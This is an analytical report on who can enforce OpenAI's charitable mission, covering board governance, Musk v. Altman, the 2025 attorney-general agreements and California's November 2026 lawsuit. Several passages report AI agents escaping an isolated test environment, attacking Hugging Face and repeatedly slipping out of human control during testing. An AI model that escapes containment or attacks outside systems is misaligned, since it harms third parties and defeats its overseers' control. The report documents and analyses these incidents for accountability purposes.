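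That reply is persuasive against a plan to end nonprofit control. It has less force against ordinary fundraising, where directors must guess whether OpenAI would do more good with more money or with less commercial influence, and a judge can't guess any better. The lawyers never expressly asked the state to defer to the board, but they stressed its "serious deliberation" and listed each independent director's credentials. Both would help the board if it ever asked a court for deference.

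### Who can sue, and who would

To sue, plaintiffs usually have to show that the defendant injured them in particular or broke a duty owed to them. A harm to all of humanity fails this test because everyone shares it. If a shared harm were enough, anyone could challenge any decision a charity made, and charities would spend money defending themselves in court. The law therefore gives enforcement to the attorney general, who sues on the public's behalf.

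There are a few exceptions. A charity's director can often sue fellow directors, and some courts will hear a person with a special interest in the charity. In California, the attorney general can also authorize a private person, called a relator, to sue in the state's name. California rejected Musk's application for this status in April 2025. Neither a translator who lost work to ChatGPT nor a safety researcher who resigned from OpenAI in protest would have a claim under charity law.

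The mission is even harder to enforce against the PBC, because only large shareholders can sue over it. According to Not For Private Gain, there was no known reported case as of May 2025 in which shareholders had enforced a PBC's public benefit, more than a decade after Delaware created the form. Shareholders would also gain little money from suing. Fried and Reiter point out that OpenAI Group's certificate protects directors who get the balance wrong from owing damages, unless they had a personal conflict of interest. The shareholders who can afford to sue also mostly want more profit.

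In ProMarket's *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose?* (2024), the law professor Roberto Tallarita asked who would enforce the duty. An enforcer needs both power and a reason to use it. Attorneys general have the power, but as Fried and Reiter summarize Tallarita's point, they are too busy and understaffed to police charities properly.

An attorney general who did sue would have to overcome the deference that courts show to directors. Suppose California challenged the release of a model that had helped criminals write malware. The judge would ask whether the directors had informed themselves, had no conflict of interest, and honestly believed that the release served the mission, not whether it was wise. Directors who had read the safety tests and decided that cheap access would help more people than it harmed would probably win, even if the judge thought them mistaken. They would be much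 more likely to lose if they had never asked for the tests, or if one of them owned a company that stood to benefit from the release. Courts are therefore better at enforcing the duties of care and loyalty than the mission itself.

The vagueness of the mission makes the duty harder to enforce. Fried and Reiter compare OpenAI with Hershey, the chocolate company, which a charitable trust controls to fund a school. A judge can check whether Hershey's money reached the school but has no similar way to check whether a new version of ChatGPT benefited humanity.

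### Whether legal control is enough

Some scholars doubt that better legal rights would help much. Lévesque's report for the AI Now Institute, *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026), compares three companies that say they want AI to benefit humanity. Google is an ordinary for-profit corporation, OpenAI has changed its form twice, and Anthropic combines a public benefit corporation with a trust that helps choose its directors. She concludes that all three end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest", largely because AI costs so much. Anthropic, for example, had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 but still made an operating loss of $1.26 billion.

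If such different structures all give way to the same pressure, another right to sue might change little. But the claim that "any" structure gives way is too strong. OpenAI gave up its plan to end nonprofit control after talking to the two attorneys general, even though investors had wanted a simpler corporate structure and some had made their funding conditional on it.

Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, a 2026 article in the Arizona State Law Journal, comes closest to Lévesque's view but argues from the economics of startups. He distinguishes control on paper from control in practice. Investors pay in installments and can withhold the next one. A partner like Microsoft supplies computing power as well as cash, and a famous chief executive can threaten to leave and take the staff. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but they took him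 back within five days.

Weiss adds that even a director who cares only about the public might sensibly give in if the company would otherwise fail, to society's detriment. This is a problem for anyone who relies on the attorneys general, because such a director could plausibly argue that giving in was the duty, and a court would have trouble proving otherwise. Outside directors, however loyal, may also know too little about the technology to recognize a danger.

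Weiss thinks there are limits to how far these structures should be defended, because they can drive away money and talent that a careful company needs. He therefore rejects the idea that officials should automatically intervene when a company weakens one. He also thinks two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, are too few to show how well such structures work.

The best evidence against this pessimism is that the states got results in 2025 without suing. OpenAI wanted them not to object to its restructuring, so they could make it accept 20 conditions without worrying about deference or proving what benefits humanity. Their leverage was greatest before the deal closed, but some of it remains. Senior PBC executives must now be available to meet the attorneys general at least quarterly, and a specific promise, such as publishing an annual report, is much easier to enforce than a duty to humanity.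 California has also been willing to go to court. In November 2026 it sued OpenAI over a break-in at another company by OpenAI's agents.

### Proposals for stronger enforcement

Not For Private Gain proposed a two-part remedy in May 2025. The PBC's certificate would make the mission and the Charter the first duty of its directors and officers. OpenAI would also either give the nonprofit enough power to enforce that duty, including the power to fire the PBC's directors and executives, or write into the certificate another enforcement system at least as independent as the attorneys general. Delaware law would allow this, since a certificate can include almost any rule for running a company that doesn't conflict with state law.

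Tech Policy Press suggested that the enforcer could be the attorneys general themselves or an independent commission of AI experts. It also proposed adding more detail to the certificate about what makes AGI safe and what it means for everyone to benefit. Weiss thinks ordinary corporations can already do much of this by contract, for instance by giving safety-minded shareholders a veto.

The 2025 agreements adopted part of the first proposal but left enforcement with the attorneys general. An expert commission would help the attorneys general, who are short of time and knowledge, though someone would have to appoint and pay its members without controlling them. Making the certificate more detailed might help more and be easier to do. A court can easily tell whether OpenAI skipped an outside test that its certificate required, even if it can't tell whether a release benefits humanity.

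These rights would do little without people to exercise them. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC.

### The Ben & Jerry's comparison

Fried and Reiter warn that OpenAI's directors could do too much to protect the mission, as well as too little, which is what most critics fear. They call such directors "self-appointed mission guardians" because the directors choose their own successors and can overrule investors. If guardians misjudge, they can both hurt investors and set back their own cause. Fried and Reiter call this Ben & Jerry's risk, after the ice cream maker where they think it first occurred.

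When Unilever, the consumer goods company, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an unusual board in which nine of the eleven seats went to independent directors who chose their own replacements. The independent directors had the main say over the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, while Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled money and operations. The two sides kept their disputes private for two decades.

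In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's board decided to end sales in territory that Israel has occupied since 1967, and the company announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value in a short time, though it had also just reported disappointing results. A year later, Unilever settled a lawsuit with the licensee by giving him permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names.

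The board sued Unilever in 2022, settled, and sued again in 2024. Unilever then spun off its ice cream business, and the new parent company imposed term limits that forced out the board's chair and two other independent directors. The rest resigned in January 2026 rather than sign the new parent company's code of conduct. Former directors have challenged the changes in court.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI in November 2023. The board dismissed Altman, apparently partly out of concern about safety, and nearly destroyed the company. Altman returned, most of the directors left, and several safety-minded researchers later left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter don't expect a repeat soon, since OpenAI has new directors, strong rivals and employees who can take their ideas elsewhere. They think the risk will grow over the long run, as directors and circumstances change.

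They prefer Anthropic's arrangement, in which a large enough majority of shareholders can remove the trustees who appoint most of its board. They admit that this "kill switch" also makes the trustees more likely to do too little. Fried discloses serving as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper discusses.

The comparison shows that good intentions don't make a board competent, but it is weaker than it first looks because the two boards had very different powers. Ben & Jerry's directors failed because Unilever controlled the assets and could sell them over the board's objections. OpenAI's directors had full formal control and lost to employees and investors who threatened to leave. In both cases, the people with the money or the talent beat the board. That fits Weiss's argument about informal power at least as well as it fits a warning about guardians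 who are too strong.

The harm is also harder to measure at OpenAI. The ice cream stayed on sale, so the ice cream company's board plainly failed by its own standard. Nobody knows how safe OpenAI would have been if its board had never acted, and Fried and Reiter say only that it "may well" have become less safe. OpenAI's investors narrowly avoided disaster, and OpenAI had warned them from 2019 that the mission came ahead of their returns. Fried and Reiter concede that harm to investors doesn't prove failure if the mission gains from it, and that they don't know whether society is better off with guardians like OpenAI's.

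The biggest difference from Ben & Jerry's may be that OpenAI's directors answer to an attorney general. Fried and Reiter argue that the Ben & Jerry's board had strayed from its historical mission, which concerned matters such as sustainable farming and support for nonprofits, and from a promise to be nonpartisan. Unilever had to contest that under its own contracts. If OpenAI's nonprofit board took up a political cause unrelated to AGI, an attorney general could ask a court to stop it under the same *Oberly* rule that Not For Private Gain proposes using against a board that puts profit first.

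## What happened when the duty was tested

Views on enforcement differ on whether directors can act against the company's financial interest, whether anyone can sue them if they don't, and whether attorneys general use their powers. Events since 2023 are relevant to all three questions, but few are clear tests of any of them.

### Whether the board can act against the company's financial interest

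On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit voted to dismiss Altman as chief executive. They were Sutskever, Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. Altman and Brockman held the other two seats. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it but gave no examples.

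Toner gave examples in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about safety processes. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He had written the independent directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and he had not checked all of it with the people involved.

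The dismissal put at risk an imminent sale of employee shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees, Sutskever among them, had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft. Executives told the board that losing Altman would destroy OpenAI, and that destroying it would be inconsistent with the mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent. The Charter gives her some support, because the mission doesn't require OpenAI itself to build AGI, but hardly any of the staff agreed with her. Altman returned within five days, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, alongside two new directors, the software executive Bret Taylor and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers.

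Taylor and Summers oversaw a review by the law firm WilmerHale. According to OpenAI's summary, published in March 2024, the lawyers found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances.

If the review is right, the directors never chose safety over profit, and November 2023 is weak evidence about which comes first. The review warrants caution, though, because OpenAI released only a summary and both people who oversaw it had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back. Candor and safety are also hard to separate, since a board that gets false information about safety processes can't weigh safety against profit. The episode does show that directors could use their legal power at great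 cost to investors, but could not make their decision last. Toner and McCauley concluded in *The Economist* in May 2024 that self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit.

The SSC has had an easier time with smaller decisions. Kolter, its chair, testified at the Musk trial in May 2026 that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and that its requests for more data had delayed others. He also said it had met no pushback, according to Not For Private Gain. OpenAI hasn't disclosed which models these were, how long they were delayed or what the delays cost. The lack of pushback may mean that executives accept the committee's authority, or that the committee has never asked for anything that would cost OpenAI much money.

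A harder case came in July 2026, when about 700 AI agents escaped the isolated environment where OpenAI was testing them on cybersecurity tasks. They spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI took about a week to realize that its agents were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

The models were still being tested, so a power to delay releases would not have prevented this. But the SSC's remit also covers development, and there had been warnings. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the tests and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee.

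OpenAI has said the SSC will oversee its investigation of the incident. In August the company also paused some training and testing of Astra, then an unreleased model, while it tightened security. The pause was probably expensive, but Not For Private Gain describes it as the company's decision and mentions no order from the SSC.

At the trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave the critics another reason for doubt. When a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, Taylor replied that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That was a fair answer about research, but it left out the nonprofit's job of overseeing the PBC.

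Christiano's arrival in September 2026 gave the SSC more technical expertise. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and that developers should slow down "as necessary". A director with those views is much more likely than most to vote for an expensive delay. He also asked outsiders to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which is difficult while the committee's decisions stay private.

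Evidence from the Musk case also raised questions about other directors' financial interests. The *OpenAI Report Card* puts Altman's stakes in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion. About $1.7 billion was in Helion Energy, a fusion company that was negotiating to sell power to OpenAI. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all owned shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the 2025 agreements. Not For Private Gain found that six of the ten directors who served before Christiano joined had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. For instance, Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and the banks that Vélez and Vince run are OpenAI customers.

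Some of these ties matter more than others. A bank that buys OpenAI's software gains little from OpenAI's profits and might well prefer a more cautious supplier. Someone who owns part of Cerebras gains when OpenAI buys more chips, and so has a reason to want OpenAI to grow quickly. OpenAI's 2019 rule would have covered none of these ties. Owning shares doesn't prove that a director voted on a contract, but OpenAI has not published the details of its conflict-of-interest policy, so outsiders can't check when directors must abstain. A committee of the House of Representatives has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the federal securities regulator to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI lists its shares.

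### Musk v. Altman

Musk's lawsuit is the closest anyone has come to having a court rule on the duty. He had given OpenAI about $38 million, and he argued that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity into a business for private gain. He filed the suit in federal court in August 2024, after withdrawing an earlier one in state court.

In April 2025, Attorney General Rob Bonta's office refused to let Musk sue on California's behalf, writing that it did not see how his case served the public interest. Two months earlier, Musk had led a $97.4 billion offer for the nonprofit's assets, which OpenAI (2025) called a "fake takeover bid" in its counterclaims. Musk was one of the few people who could afford to fight OpenAI for two years, but he also owned a competitor.

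In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while Musk's lawsuit went on, because he had not shown that he was likely enough to win. She offered an early trial because of the public interest in the case. She left open whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, but indicated that if they had, converting the nonprofit's assets to private use would cause serious harm.

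Musk's *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) listed 21 claims, including racketeering and false advertising. The jury that deliberated in May 2026 considered breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment, and a claim that Microsoft had aided the breach. After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, as Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted it.

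Musk had three years to bring the charitable-trust claim. He sued in August 2024, so the breach had to have happened, or he had to have discovered it, after August 2021. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit arm dated from 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least not apparent to him, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 on terms that he said removed the profit caps. Gonzalez Rogers had twice declined to dismiss the case on this ground because the two sides disagreed about the facts, and the jury believed OpenAI.

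No judge or jury has decided whether OpenAI broke its duty to its charitable purpose. The jurors found only that Musk had sued too late, although OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters they had found OpenAI to be a "mission-driven organization". Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, had no better basis for believing he would have won on the trust claim. He said he planned to appeal, but even a successful appeal on timing would probably lead to another trial before anyone ruled on the duty.

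The case shows that a donor can get a charitable-trust claim as far as a jury. It also shows that a time limit is hard to apply when an organization changes gradually. A donor who sued in 2019 would have struggled because the rules that year still put the mission first, but waiting for clearer proof risked missing the deadline. California generally gives its attorney general ten years to enforce a charitable trust, so the verdict against Musk would not settle the matter for the state.

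More recent private plaintiffs have relied on consumer-protection law instead. On 12 November 2026, four advocacy groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX over incidents in which AI agents had acted outside human control. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names both the OpenAI Foundation and the PBC. One of the groups' lawyers, Tyler Whitmer, also co-wrote Not For Private Gain's September report. The statute the groups rely on, California's Unfair Competition Law, applies to Google as much as to OpenAI, so they could win completely without the court deciding what OpenAI's special duty requires.

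### How the attorneys general have used their power

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to end the nonprofit's control. A public benefit corporation would run the whole business. The nonprofit would receive shares in it, at a price informed by independent advisers, and fund charitable work in areas such as health, education and science. OpenAI said, accurately, that its existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people financing the mission, a restriction the structure was designed to impose.

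OpenAI dropped the plan on 5 May 2025, which addressed its critics' main concern. Taylor credited conversations with civic leaders and with the offices of the attorneys general of California and Delaware. A funding round of up to $40 billion, led by the Japanese investor SoftBank, would have shrunk if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year, so the company had a strong reason to reach a deal. Open letters and Musk's lawsuit also put pressure on the company, which makes the states' influence hard to measure.

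The settlement followed in October. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes a year and a half of investigation and "extensive negotiations", considerably more attention than Tallarita's picture of overstretched charity regulators would suggest. But the states also allowed OpenAI to drop the profit caps, so investors still got most of what they wanted.

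Critics wanted Bonta to reopen the deal after the Musk case produced new evidence. The EyesOnOpenAI coalition asked him to check whether the Foundation's structure made its oversight independent enough, according to a press release from the Economic Security Project. California did go to court, but over the Hugging Face attack rather than the deal.

### California's lawsuit of November 2026

Bonta opened an investigation in September 2026, served a subpoena at the end of the month, and sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing,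 after publicly disclosing 27 such incidents.

The legal grounds are unfair competition and public nuisance (interference with rights that a whole community shares). The introduction to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites neither the Charter nor the 2025 agreements. *Vinyas's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, summarizes the claims as nuisance, deception and unfair conduct, with no claim under charity law.

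Bonta probably chose these grounds because they are easier to prove. The state can sue the PBC directly for what it did, without overcoming a court's deference to charity directors or showing what would have benefited humanity. But the accusation is close to the one the state would make in a charity case. It alleges that OpenAI's culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", which is the trade-off that the 2025 rule on safety decisions is supposed to prevent. Evidence about how OpenAI made those decisions could therefore be useful in a later case about the duty.

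The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from those practices, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation apiece, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted every customer who saw a misleading statement. The orders matter more than the penalties because a judge could require specific safeguards and punish OpenAI for ignoring them.

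OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards. His objection has some merit, since models from Anthropic and Meta also broke into other organizations' systems. But Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious, and other labs' failures are a weak defense against a charge of misleading the public.

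Pusateri said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, but the state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. The 2025 agreements already gave the state regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders, but the dispute suggests that the state did not learn what it wanted to know from those meetings.

In the complaint, the state also quotes a warning from "current and former employees" about catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term". The same words appear in Christiano's statement on joining the board of the Foundation, which is now a defendant.

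### Compliance with the 2025 agreements

Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI's compliance with 20 commitments in September 2026. Its authors are advocates who had opposed the restructuring, and they worked from public information.

| Rating | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The nonprofit holds its controlling shares; the Charter is still public |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Meetings with the attorneys general; directors' annual training |
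| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
| Uncertain or to be determined | 3 | Committees of independent directors; annual report |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Mission-only rule on safety; resources for the nonprofit; majority of independent directors |

The critics did not rate any commitment as an outright breach. Coming from critics, that is some evidence of compliance, but "presumed compliant" mostly means that they had seen no sign of a violation. For example, nothing about the timing or content of the meetings with the attorneys general is public.

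The three most serious ratings rest on different kinds of evidence. For its rating on the mission-only rule, Not For Private Gain relies mainly on the Hugging Face incident. The failures were real, but they don't prove a breach, because the rule governs what the PBC's directors may consider, and nobody has shown that those directors weighed stockholders' interests or took part in the decisions. The rating on resources rests largely on missing information, because the contract that sets out the PBC's support for the nonprofit is secret. It was known, however, that the nonprofit still had no chief executive. The directors' business ties are public, and the disagreement over independence is about whether those ties are serious enough to matter. Altman is the only director who works for the company, and the agreements leave the PBC board to judge whether the others are independent.

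The best-documented lapse concerns a promise outside the 20 commitments. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, calls for a review at least once a year. By September 2026, OpenAI had not updated it for 17 months, though it may have reviewed it without making changes. The framework also envisaged new safeguards before any model reached a "critical" level of capability. OpenAI plainly reversed that order, giving Astra the designation for cybersecurity and promising the update afterwards.

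The annual report on the mission should be the easiest commitment to check. OpenAI had not published one by September 2026, and none appears to have come out by early December, more than a year after the restructuring. If the deadline was the anniversary on 28 October, OpenAI missed it. But "at least annually" could also mean once per calendar year, which would give OpenAI until the end of December.
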